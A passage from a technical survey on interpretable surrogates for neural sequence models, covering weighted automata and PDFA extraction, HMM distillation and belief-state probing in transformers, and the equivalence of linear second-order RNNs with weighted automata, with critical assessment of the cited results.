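In a more revealing test, Okudono and colleagues trained a network on a function that no WA can compute. The function takes strings of digits and parentheses. Its value is 1 − (1/2)^N if the parentheses are balanced and nested to depth N, and 0 otherwise. The rank theorem explains why no WA can compute it. If the rows include the prefixes "(", "((", "(((", and so on, and the columns include the suffixes ")", "))", ")))", and so on, then each of these rows has exactly one non-zero entry among these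 columns, and each has it in a different column. None of these rows is a combination of the others, so the rank is infinite.

After Okudono and colleagues dropped negligible weights, the WAs they extracted looked like automata for balanced parentheses up to a fixed depth. They call these structures human-interpretable, and the pattern is recognizable. But for the same network, the depth was one with a lenient search setting and two with a stricter one. A reader who saw only the first diagram would have concluded that the network could not handle nested parentheses, when the search had stopped too early. The pattern is also easier to recognize if the reader already knows that the network is supposed to match parentheses.

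### Extracting deterministic automata instead

Weiss and colleagues adapted L\* to extract PDFAs because they wanted automata that are deterministic like the network, fast to run, and certain to output probabilities. The main obstacle is that an RNN can produce a slightly different next-symbol distribution after every string, so a learner that requires equal rows would never finish. They therefore set a tolerance t, usually 0.1, and treat two prefixes as equivalent if the network's conditional probabilities after them differ by at most t on every suffix in the table. They compare conditional probabilities because the probabilities of whole long strings are all close to zero and would look alike.

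With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.38 is close enough to both 0.30 and 0.46, but those two are not close enough to each other. The algorithm therefore splits the prefixes into groups in which every pair is close, then splits those groups further until each symbol leads from any given group to only one group. The final groups become the automaton's states. If the algorithm runs out of time, it returns its current automaton, which is within the tolerance for every prefix in its table followed by any one symbol.

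Weiss and colleagues compared PDFAs with spectral WAs and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from counts of what followed the last few symbols. For four of their networks, the table shows how often the extracted model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's.

| Training data | PDFA | Spectral WA | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of nine states | 0% (9 states) | 0% (80 states) | 12.9% |
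| SPiCe 2 (synthetic) | 8.0% (962 states) | 26.3% (7 states) | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 4 (English verbs) | 30.1% (4,999 states) | 45.3% (450 states) | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 10 | 65.1% (4,987 states) | 84.5% (42 states) | 34.8% |

The first row is the strongest case for PDFAs. Both automata predict the network perfectly, but only the PDFA has nine states arranged in the original cycle, so anyone who looked at it would see what the network had learned. The algorithm also recovered the structure behind two other small languages of this kind and all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages.

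On the harder datasets from SPiCe, a competition on predicting the next symbol, the PDFAs grew to the limit of about 5,000 states without matching the network. N-grams beat both kinds of automaton on six of the ten datasets, often by a wide margin. An n-gram model is itself a PDFA, but the one for the English verbs has more than 186,000 table entries, which makes it very hard to read. Too high a tolerance can also hide structure altogether. On SPiCe 1, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a single-state automaton that disagreed with the network 38 percent of the time, while a tolerance of 0.05 produced one with 152 states that disagreed 9 percent of the time.

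### Grouping the network's hidden states

A more direct approach uses the network's hidden states. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) run the network on its training data, record the hidden state after every symbol, and cluster these vectors. Each cluster becomes a state of the weighted automaton. To get entry (i, j) of a symbol's matrix, they count how often the symbol took the network from cluster i to cluster j and divide by the number of times the symbol occurred in cluster i. A state's final weights are the shares of each label among the network's predictions from that cluster.

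All the weights are therefore non-negative, and the state vector is a probability distribution over clusters. That makes the states easier to interpret than those of a spectral WA, because each has a typical prediction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 42-state WA that classifies news, applied to the headline "recipes for health roasted leeks". Before the word "health", 89 percent of the weight is on a state that leans towards US news. After it, 54 percent is on a state with mixed predictions and 44 percent is on one that predicts the health label 94 percent of the time. Together these two states give the health label a probability of about 55 percent. A reader can follow this, but the example shows only the three states that "health" affects most, which someone had to pick out.

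Zhang and colleagues also report that their method averaged 75 percent agreement on the SPiCe datasets, against 59 percent for Weiss and colleagues' method. Their WAs had an average of 126 states across the SPiCe and small artificial languages. They did not compare their WAs with n-grams, which had been the strongest competitor. Results from the two papers are hard to combine. On one of the small artificial languages, Weiss and colleagues reported no disagreements, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76 percent agreement when they ran the same method on their own network.

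Clustering loses context because two hidden states in the same cluster may carry different information about the earlier part of the string, and the weighted automaton treats them as the same. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by defining each automaton state as a pair of the current cluster and the previous one. This raised average agreement on SPiCe to 83 percent but required more states.

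Natural language causes a second problem, sparse transitions. Most words are rare, so most combinations of a word and a cluster never occur in the data, and the corresponding matrix rows are empty. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, estimate this sparsity using Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. For a news dataset with 20,317 distinct words and 205,927 words in total, the median word occurs about twice, so with 40 clusters, at least 38 of the 40 rows in its matrix are empty.

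Those rows have to be filled, and the choice of what to put in them greatly affects the results. The next table gives the percentage of test texts on which the WA and the network gave the same label, for the news data (seven labels) and a set of Wikipedia comments (toxic or not).

| Treatment of missing rows | News | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Spread the weight evenly over all states | 60% | 86% |
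| Borrow from similar states, or stay put | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with added memory | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with added memory and extra training texts | 84% | 94% |

In the third row, the WA stays in its current state with probability 0.7. Otherwise it copies the word's transitions from other clusters, giving more weight to clusters with similar predictions. Zhang and colleagues had instead copied the transitions of the most similar word seen in the same cluster. The added memory is another probability of staying in the current state, which applies to every word and is 0.4 on the news data. Its direct effect fades quickly, and five words later only 0.6 percent of the state vector comes directly from the earlier step. The extra texts are copies of the training texts with some words replaced by synonyms or by a marker for an unknown word.

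The large gain from 26 to 80 percent comes from a rule that Wei and colleagues invented, not from new observations of the network. The rule is sensible, and the agreement shows that it often works. But most of the numbers in a rare word's matrix are guesses, and the finished WA contains nothing to distinguish them from the rows that the network produced.

The WA is also far too large to read, since forty states and 20,317 words make 32.5 million transition weights. In a follow-up, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concede that with such vocabularies the extracted rules are "difficult to grasp and interpret". They instead treat each word's matrix as a description of that word, and use these descriptions to explain which words influence the network's decisions. This explanation is derived from the WA, but nobody has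 to read the automaton itself.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

In 2025, Wickramasinghe and colleagues proposed combining all three approaches. Counterexamples would enlarge the Hankel block, spectral extraction would turn the block into a WA, and clustering the network's hidden states would help find further counterexamples. They have not yet implemented the algorithm, and as printed it does nothing when the WA and the clustered model agree with each other but not with the network, a case it should catch.

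That proposal is still about RNNs. Methods that only query the network, such as those of Ayache and colleagues and of Weiss and colleagues, would run on a transformer without changes. But Weiss and colleagues point out that the analogy with a PDFA would no longer hold, because a transformer has no fixed-size state that it updates symbol by symbol.

Agarwal and colleagues address this mismatch in their 2026 paper. They consider a transformer with a single attention layer, which computes a query, a key and a value vector for each symbol. The output at the last position is a weighted average of the values at all positions. The weight of position i is proportional to e^(q·k_i), where q is the query of the last symbol and k_i is the key at position i. They rewrite this average as a recurrence that tracks the logarithm of the sum of the weights so far and the weighted average so far. When a new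 symbol arrives, its weight is added to the sum and the average moves towards its value.

This recurrence correctly computes attention at one position, except that the printed output function mistakenly divides by the sum of the weights a second time. But it is not yet an RNN that reads a string from left to right, because it requires the last symbol's query from the first step. Running a separate copy of the recurrence for each symbol that could be last fixes this for the paper's model. This works because the model has no positional encoding (the information about word order that practical transformers add to their inputs), so a symbol's query and key are the same wherever it occurs.

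The second stage is spectral extraction, which uses all strings up to some length θ as both prefixes and suffixes. Agarwal and colleagues state that the WA is exact on strings up to length θ if the block has rank r, and they give error bounds for other cases, with sketched proofs. But even very simple attention can make the required r grow without limit. Suppose the layer gives every position equal weight, and the value is 1 for a and 0 for b. The output is then the fraction of a's in the string. For a prefix of i a's and a suffix of j b's, this is i/(i + j), and a table of these numbers has infinite rank because it is a rescaled Cauchy matrix, whose finite square blocks are all invertible. So no WA can compute this fraction. WAs can compute both the number of a's and the length of the string, but they can't divide one by the other, and attention always involves a division.

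The size of the block is the more immediate problem, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. For 26 letters and θ = 3, it has 18,279 rows and about 334 million cells, which is large but feasible. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has 2.5 billion rows and more than 10¹⁸ cells. Agarwal and colleagues write that any approach to capturing transformers over realistic vocabularies must confront this trade-off, but they do not prove it. Ayache and colleagues avoided the full table by sampling rows and columns, which loses the guarantee that comes with using every short string.

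The transformer in the paper is also much simpler than a language model. It has one layer and one attention head, and it omits the feed-forward networks that normally follow attention. A second layer's keys and values would depend on everything earlier in the string as well as the current symbol, so the recurrence would no longer apply in its current form.

The paper's other main result is a statistical test of whether a black-box model's distribution over strings is within a distance ε of a known WA. The test needs only samples, so it would be useful for any architecture. However, Agarwal and colleagues require it to accept whenever the distance is below ε and reject whenever it is above. No finite number of samples can distinguish a distance just under ε from one just over it, so the guarantee would need a gap between the thresholds for accepting and rejecting. The number of samples needed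 also grows almost in proportion to the number of strings up to the cutoff length.

Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments, and write that the computational challenges kept them from trying the method on real transformers. They promise "improved interpretability through automaton-based explanations of sequential behavior", but they don't say why such explanations would be easier to understand, or show one. The advantages they list for WAs are that one can combine automata and analyze them in parts, that algorithms exist for testing equivalence and other properties, and that spectral methods come with proofs. Those are good reasons to want a WA for verification by computer, but the paper assumes, as most of the work on RNNs did, that a WA would also help a person understand the model better.

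## Hidden Markov models as surrogates

The state vector of a hidden Markov model (HMM) consists of probabilities, so HMMs should be among the easiest weighted automata to interpret. Researchers have attached HMMs to recurrent networks, distilled them from language models and looked for their state vectors inside transformers, but they have rarely tried to interpret a distilled HMM.

### From an HMM to a weighted automaton

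An HMM with n hidden states has an initial distribution α, an n-by-n transition matrix T, and an emission matrix O with a row for each state and a column for each symbol. T holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and O holds the probabilities that a state emits each symbol. Every row of T and O sums to 1. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, which uses HMMs to describe where a model's inputs come from, gives the formula that turns an HMM into a WA:

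A_σ = T · Diag(O[:,σ])

Here O[:,σ] is the column of O for the symbol σ, and Diag puts that column on the diagonal of a matrix that is otherwise zero. The entry of A_σ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and then emitting σ. The initial vector is α, and every final weight is 1. (The paper writes α at the right-hand end of the product, which suits a T whose columns sum to 1, not its rows.)

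For example, take two states that start out equally likely. State 1 emits a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2, and state 2 does the reverse. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9. Then A_a has rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18), and A_b has rows (0.18, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.72). On the string "aab" the WA goes through these steps:

| Part of the string read | State vector | Sum | Belief (state 1, state 2) |
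|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 50%, 50% |
| a | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | 80%, 20% |
| aa | (0.296, 0.026) | 0.322 | 92%, 8% |
| aab | (0.0538, 0.0424) | 0.0962 | 56%, 44% |

The sum is the WA's value for this string, which is the probability that the output begins with it. Because this HMM never stops, giving probabilities to whole strings requires adding an end symbol that only more end symbols can follow. Dividing the state vector by its sum gives the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After two a's the process is almost certainly in state 1, but a single b then makes state 1 much less certain.

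Because the runs of an HMM cannot cancel each other out, we can also calculate how much each run contributes. The run that stays in state 1 throughout accounts for 48 percent of the value on "aab".

Still, the belief only shows which state is likely, and someone has to work out what that state stands for. An algorithm that fits an HMM to data doesn't label the states, and a different HMM may assign each string the same probability as the fitted one does, which is a problem for the claim that the states have fixed meanings.

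### Distributions that no finite HMM can produce

Some WAs compute probability distributions that no HMM with finitely many states can match. Here is one with three states and the single letter a. Its initial vector is (0.325, 0.325, 0), its final vector is (1, 1, 0), and A_a has rows (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 0.3, −0.4) and (0, 0.4, 0.3). Each letter halves the whole state vector and also rotates its last two entries by about 53.13 degrees. The value on a string of n letters is

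f(n) = 0.325 · (1/2)ⁿ · (1 + cos(n · 53.13°))

No value is negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The values for all n sum to 1. The probability falls from 0.65 for the empty string to 0.0026 for three letters, then rises to 0.0094 for five.

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the longest-lasting oscillations of an automaton with non-negative weights, such as an HMM, repeat after a whole number of steps. The rotation in this WA never repeats, because its angle of 53.13 degrees (an angle of the 3-4-5 triangle) is not a rational fraction of a full turn. An HMM can approximate the distribution but would need infinitely many states to match it exactly.

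Denis and Esposito prove a more general result in *Rational stochastic languages*. For WAs with rational weights, no program can list automata that cover all the probability distributions such WAs compute without also listing some automata that do not compute distributions. A program can list all the HMMs with rational probabilities, so those HMMs must miss some of the distributions. The choice of surrogate therefore involves a trade-off, because HMMs are easy to check for validity but no equally simple format covers all the distributions WAs can compute.

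### HMMs attached to recurrent networks

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, combined HMMs with LSTMs, a widely used kind of recurrent network. They first trained an HMM with 10 or 20 states on the data, then fed its belief state into the output layer of a small LSTM, which only had to correct the HMM's mistakes. They hoped this would keep the LSTM small enough for people to interpret its coordinates one by one. In a second version, they trained both parts together.

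The text data were a million characters of Shakespeare and five million characters of Linux source code. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the next character for the version trained in sequence, with a 10-state HMM. Values closer to zero are better.

| LSTM dimensions | Linux, LSTM alone | Linux, hybrid | Shakespeare, LSTM alone | Shakespeare, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.41 | −2.30 |
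| 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.23 | −2.19 |
| 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −2.10 | −2.13 |
| 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −2.03 | −2.05 |

The HMM helps a very small LSTM, but the benefit mostly disappears as the LSTM grows. On Shakespeare it becomes a slight loss, although joint training did better, scoring −1.97 at 20 dimensions. The comparison also favors the hybrid because it has more parameters. On Shakespeare, a 5-dimensional LSTM with a 20-state HMM scores −2.26 with 2,165 parameters, while a 10-dimensional LSTM alone scores −2.23 with 2,130.

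They also predicted heartbeats from the signals of intensive-care patients, and the HMM did surprisingly well on its own. With data from a single patient, a 10-state HMM scored −0.34, while the best model scored −0.33. With several patients and continuous measurements, the HMM, the LSTMs and the hybrids all scored −0.54. The HMM alone could apparently have handled this task, which would have been better for interpretability than any hybrid.

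The HMM is a component of the hybrid rather than a surrogate for it, so reading it explains only part of each prediction. An earlier version of the paper includes a surrogate, a 20-state HMM that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted to the hidden states of a two-layer LSTM. On Shakespeare it scored −2.74, worse than the −2.50 of a 20-state HMM trained directly on the text. This result is not encouraging, though the score measures how well the surrogate predicts Shakespeare, not how well it matches the LSTM.

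The evidence on whether the models aid understanding consists of colored text and a decision tree. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez colored each character of the Linux code by its HMM state and found that some states corresponded to comments and indentation, punctuation, or capitalized variable names. They also grouped the LSTM's hidden states into ten clusters, colored the text the same way, and found that the clusters corresponded to similar features, including opening and closing brackets. Finally, they used a decision tree to predict one LSTM coordinate from the preceding characters and found that the coordinate mostly tracked comment symbols.

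These pictures show that some states correspond to things people have words for. But the LSTM's clusters were about as easy to name as the HMM's states, so the pictures don't show that the HMM was the more readable part. Nobody tested whether readers could predict or explain the model's outputs better with the HMM than without it. The conclusion that hybrids "combine the interpretability of HMMs with the predictive power of RNNs" assumes that HMMs are interpretable.

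### HMMs distilled from language models

The largest HMM surrogates have a different purpose, which is to help language models obey constraints such as using certain words. To write a sentence that must contain "snow", a program should multiply the model's probability for each possible next token by the probability that the finished sentence will contain "snow" if that token is chosen. Computing the second probability exactly means summing over all possible continuations, and with 30 tokens to go and a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 10¹⁴¹ of them.

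*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) takes the second probability from an HMM instead. Its system, GeLaTo, samples sentences from GPT2-large and trains an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on them. In an HMM the future depends on the past only through the current hidden state, so GeLaTo can compute the probabilities backwards from the end of the sentence and reuse them. The language model still supplies the probabilities for fluent text.

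*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) extends the method to any constraint that a deterministic finite automaton can check. Its system, Ctrl-G, computes the probability that the automaton will eventually accept, for each pair of a hidden state and an automaton state. The amount of computation grows as n · m · h² for n tokens, an automaton with m transitions and an HMM with h hidden states. The resulting probabilities are exact for the HMM but only approximate those of the language model.

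Both systems always satisfied the constraints on a benchmark that asks for sentences with given keywords. In a text-editing test, Ctrl-G with a 7-billion-parameter model produced acceptable continuations that met the constraints 92 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-4, then a leading model.

Even a poor HMM would reach 100 percent, because any token that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy gets probability zero, so the figure is not evidence that the HMM is faithful. Fidelity is reflected in the quality of the text. When Zhang, Dang and colleagues generated sentences with HMMs from different stages of training, the HMMs that fitted GPT2-large better also produced sentences closer to the human-written references.

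These HMMs are very large. According to *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an HMM with h hidden states and V tokens has h² transition probabilities, hV emission probabilities and h initial probabilities. With 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, this comes to 223 million parameters, the figure given in *Norm-Q* (2025), which is about compressing such HMMs. For comparison, GPT2-large has 774 million. The HMM that Ctrl-G uses for text editing has 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Zhang, Kung and colleagues call it a "white-box approximation" of the language model, but reading its transition probabilities at one per second would take about 34 years.

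Later work also uses HMMs because they are tractable. *TRACE Back from the Future* computes the expected probability that a text will have some attribute, and calls tractability the key advantage of HMMs. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) says that GeLaTo and Ctrl-G use HMMs for their ability to model sequences tractably. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) again combines a distilled HMM with a finite automaton, and *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) addresses constraints written as non-deterministic automata.

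This is good evidence for query tractability, since the HMM makes it practical to compute the answer to a question that is intractable for the language model, but it is no evidence for traceability. Ctrl-G used an HMM with eight times as many states as GeLaTo's because a larger HMM gave better text and the method didn't require a person to read the HMM.

### Belief states inside transformers

A distilled HMM imitates a network's outputs. Other researchers have tested whether the network itself contains the HMM's belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from known HMMs. They recorded the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer adds to. They then used linear probing, in this case linear regression, to predict the correct belief state from this vector.

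Their first HMM, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3's outputs can produce form a fractal pattern. The probe recovered the same pattern from a 64-dimensional residual stream. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the center of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artifact of the fitting.

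A network could pass this test by representing only its next-symbol predictions, because in Mess3 these determine the belief. The second process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, so a network that represented only next-symbol predictions could not distinguish them. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (0.31). The probe found these beliefs only when it was given the activations of all layers together.

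Part of this result is expected, because a network that predicts as well as possible at every future step has to keep all the information from the past that matters for the future, which the belief state summarizes. But the network doesn't have to keep this information in a form that a linear map can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

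When the data come from a known HMM, there is a good case for describing the trained network with that HMM. The two agree on both their outputs and an internal quantity, so "92 percent state 1" describes something one can find in the network. However, Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs the way an HMM does, by multiplying by a matrix and rescaling. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question and interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs.

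Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, went beyond HMMs. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on processes that no finite HMM can generate but a small generalized HMM can. A generalized HMM is nearly the same thing as a WA whose values are probabilities, and it allows negative weights. One process, called Moon, needs only three dimensions. (The "quantum" in the title refers to the mathematics of the processes. The networks ran on ordinary computers.)

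Linear probes recovered the state vectors of these small models too. The similarities between pairs of recovered vectors matched the true ones with an R² of at least 0.99. For beliefs from an HMM-style approximation that remembers the last three symbols, R² was between 0.36 and 0.56. That approximation is a fairly weak baseline, and a larger HMM might do better. Still, the results suggest that a compact WA can describe a network better than an HMM does. However, the WA lacks the feature that was the reason for preferring HMMs, because the entries of its state vector are no longer probabilities of hidden states.

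When a single HMM would be too large to read, several smaller ones may work as a surrogate. If five independent variables with three states each influence a string, a single HMM needs 3⁵ = 243 states to track them all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that transformers trained on such data instead keep a separate probability distribution for each variable, which here would take only 15 probabilities. A person could read five three-state HMMs much more easily than one with 243 states.

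### From known HMMs to natural text

All these networks were trained on the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models that had not been trained on such processes, with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by an HMM, using 40 HMMs in all. After several thousand letters the models' predictions stopped improving, and linear probes could then recover the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

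They also replaced the belief encoded in the representations at the last ten positions with another one, and the model's prediction moved to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model uses the part of the activations where the probe finds the belief.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. For most HMM families, probes still recovered the beliefs that the HMM would assign to those letters surprisingly well. The better evidence is the further improvement on genuine HMM sequences, but some HMMs showed no such improvement. Changing a belief also changes the next-letter prediction it contains, and it is still unclear whether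 the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The selected HMMs were also fairly predictable, and the models could learn them.

Natural text is harder because nobody knows the right HMM. To probe for a belief state, a researcher must first compute the correct beliefs, which requires T and O. Probing can therefore confirm an HMM that someone already has, but it can't supply one for a network trained on medical notes, for example. Shai and colleagues point out that an HMM with infinitely many states can generate any data made of tokens, so knowing that some HMM fits doesn't help. They expect the belief state for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could at best store a compressed version.

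One way around the problem is to hide a known HMM in realistic text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while nudging it at each token towards one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active feature changed to one of its two neighbors. A small transformer trained on these documents encoded the correct beliefs about the active feature with an R² of 0.49. But a transformer trained on text where the feature could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the score comes from recognizing how each feature affects the words, and only about 0.08 comes from having learned the ring.

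Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model trained on ordinary text, without planting any beforehand. Levinson grouped the model's features and looked for groups whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs would. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test of whether position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Only one of those five also scored well when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner of the shape and checked whether the text changed accordingly.

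The corners of that shape seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. This candidate passed the prediction test only near the corners, although a belief state should be most informative in the middle, where the model is uncertain. A second language model, asked to classify text from near the second-person corner, was right only 7 percent of the time. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they fall far short of providing an HMM that someone could read in place of Gemma.

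## Linear second-order recurrent networks as weighted automata

All the surrogates so far were separate models that imitate a network. A linear second-order recurrent network (linear 2-RNN) needs no such surrogate because it is already a weighted automaton, with the same parameters. This makes it a good test of the transparency assumption.

### Second-order networks

An Elman network adds the contributions of the previous state and the current symbol. A second-order network multiplies them instead. Its input at each step is a vector x with d coordinates, and every coordinate of the new hidden state depends on all the products of one old coordinate and one input coordinate:

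new h_j = z( sum over i and k of h_i · x_k · W[i, k, j] )

Here W is an n × d × n tensor, or three-dimensional table, of weights, and z is a nonlinear function such as tanh. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden state's coordinates, usually passed through another nonlinear function. The linear 2-RNN omits both nonlinear functions.

Multiplication suits automata because the next state of a finite automaton depends on the combination of current state and symbol. The network can implement a given deterministic automaton with one hidden unit per state if W[i, k, j] is 1 when symbol k leads from state i to state j, and 0 otherwise. The hidden state then contains a single 1, in the unit for the automaton's current state.

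An Elman network without its nonlinear function cannot do this. For strings of a given length, each letter adds an amount to the output that depends only on the letter and its position. The outputs for "aa" and "bb" must therefore have the same sum as those for "ab" and "ba". But if a network outputs 1 when the number of a's is odd and 0 otherwise, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

Their fit with automata made second-order networks a natural choice for Giles and colleagues, who published some of the first work on automaton extraction in 1992. They trained nonlinear second-order networks on example strings and grouped the hidden states into the states of a finite automaton. This grouping is approximate, unlike the exact correspondence between linear second-order networks and weighted automata.

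### The equivalence theorem

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that linear 2-RNNs with n hidden units compute exactly the same functions as WAs with n states when each input symbol is represented by a one-hot vector. This vector has a 1 in the symbol's position and 0 everywhere else.

The proof stacks the WA's matrices like sheets of paper. Let W[i, σ, j] be the entry of A_σ in row i and column j. When the network reads the one-hot vector for σ, every term from another symbol's sheet is multiplied by 0, and the update becomes

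new h = h · A_σ

This is the same as the WA's update. If the network starts from the initial vector α, its hidden state equals the WA's state vector before the first symbol. If the two are equal after some prefix, they are also equal after the next symbol, so by induction they agree on every string. With the final vector β as output weights, the network therefore gives the same value as the WA. Conversely, slicing the network's tensor into one matrix per symbol gives back the WA. Neither conversion changes any weights, so both models consist of the same kn² + 2n numbers.

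As a network, the letter counter has two hidden units and a tensor with eight entries, of which five are 1 and three are 0. The letter a is the vector (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), so x_a and x_b are the two input coordinates:

new h₁ = (x_a + x_b) · h₁

new h₂ = x_a · h₁ + (x_a + x_b) · h₂

The network starts at (1, 0) and outputs h₂. Since x_a + x_b is always 1, the first unit stays at 1, and the second increases by 1 each time the network reads an a.

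### What continuous inputs add

The network can also take input vectors that don't correspond to any symbol. Suppose a scanner reads a smudged letter as 70 percent likely to be an a. The input (0.7, 0.3) raises the second unit by 0.7, so three such letters give 2.1, which is the expected number of a's. More generally, the output is linear in each input vector separately, so the values on ordinary strings determine the values on all sequences of vectors.

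Rabusseau and colleagues use this property to extend spectral learning to continuous data. Each training example gives one linear equation for the unknown values on strings of the same length, and enough equations determine those values. Fourteen noiseless random examples would be enough to recover the letter counter exactly (two of length one, four of length two and eight of length three). But the simplest version of the method needs dˡ examples of length l, which for 300-dimensional word vectors means 27 million examples of length three.

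Language models also turn each token into a vector, called an embedding. With a fixed vocabulary, a linear 2-RNN that takes embeddings as input is still a WA with one matrix per token. Each token's matrix is a weighted sum of the d sheets, with the entries of the token's embedding as the weights.

### The label and the numbers

Suppose one team extracts a WA from a network, another trains a linear 2-RNN, and both end up with the same weights. The two models are equally transparent, so calling one an "automaton" does not make it more so. If WAs have an advantage, it must come from properties of the model, such as its linearity, its size, or the sparsity or sign of its weights.

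Of these properties, only linearity is common to all WAs. Size ranges from the letter counter's two states to the 175 or so in Eyraud and Ayache's best automata. A sparse automaton lacks most of the possible arrows, so a reader has fewer runs to consider, but spectral extraction generally gives every arrow a nonzero weight. Non-negative weights, which HMMs have, prevent runs from cancelling each other out, but many extracted WAs have some negative weights. A paper that relies on small size, sparsity or non-negative weights therefore has to show that its own automaton has that property.

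Calling a linear second-order recurrent network (2-RNN) a weighted automaton helps people find the relevant theorems, but those theorems apply to the network whatever it is called. Any algorithm for weighted automata, including the one for computing SHAP values, can also run on a linear 2-RNN.

The label still matters in recent work. *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) adds a linear recurrence, typically with 4 to 32 states, to a transformer and feeds its state vector into every layer. Mohri lists "Theoretical Transparency" as an advantage over "black-box RNNs" because the recurrence corresponds exactly to a WA. But the recurrence is itself an RNN. The correspondence does help Mohri prove what such models can compute, for example that two states are enough to track whether a count is odd or even in strings of any length. It doesn't explain what a particular set of trained matrices does,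 and the transformer around them is as hard to interpret as before.

### What linearity contributes

The best reply is that linearity is enough on its own. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) mention being "amenable to analysis" as a benefit of linear models, with good reason. A whole passage changes the state of a WA through a single matrix, the product of the matrices for its symbols. An analyst can compute this matrix once and apply it to any state the passage starts from. In an Elman network, no single matrix describes a passage's effect, because the effect of the nonlinear function depends on the starting state.

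A matrix also has eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along certain directions. If an eigenvalue is 0, reading the symbol erases the state's component in that direction. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves the component, and −1 flips its sign.

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, show how useful this can be. They studied DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer whose transition matrix is

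A = I − β · k · kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, and the layer computes the number β and the unit-length vector k from the current input. This matrix multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. Earlier theory implied that a DeltaNet could track shuffled objects only if at least one of its heads (parallel copies of the recurrence within a layer) learned to set β to 2, which gives an eigenvalue of −1.

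Siems and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters on records of Python sessions that shuffle five variables, then looked for such a head. Only one, in layer 12, consistently had β close to 2. They then scaled down β for each head in that layer in turn to remove the negative eigenvalues. Accuracy fell only when they scaled down β for the head they had identified.

This is good evidence that linearity helps, since the researchers used a quantity with a known mathematical meaning to find where in a large network the tracking happens. However, they did not write out an automaton for the head, and they knew the task's structure because they had designed it. They also worked directly on the network rather than on a surrogate. If the benefit comes from linearity, a linear network doesn't need a WA surrogate, and for a nonlinear network the benefit is limited by how faithful the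 surrogate is.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) formally compare how far parallel hardware can speed up linear and nonlinear RNNs. The matrix products in a linear RNN can be grouped in any way, so a computer can process many parts of a text at once and then combine the results. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate that a linear RNN takes at most about 3 times as many sequential steps as a transformer, while some nonlinear RNNs would take 16 to 20 times as many. The estimate for nonlinear RNNs assumes that certain problems have no faster parallel solution, which nobody has proved.

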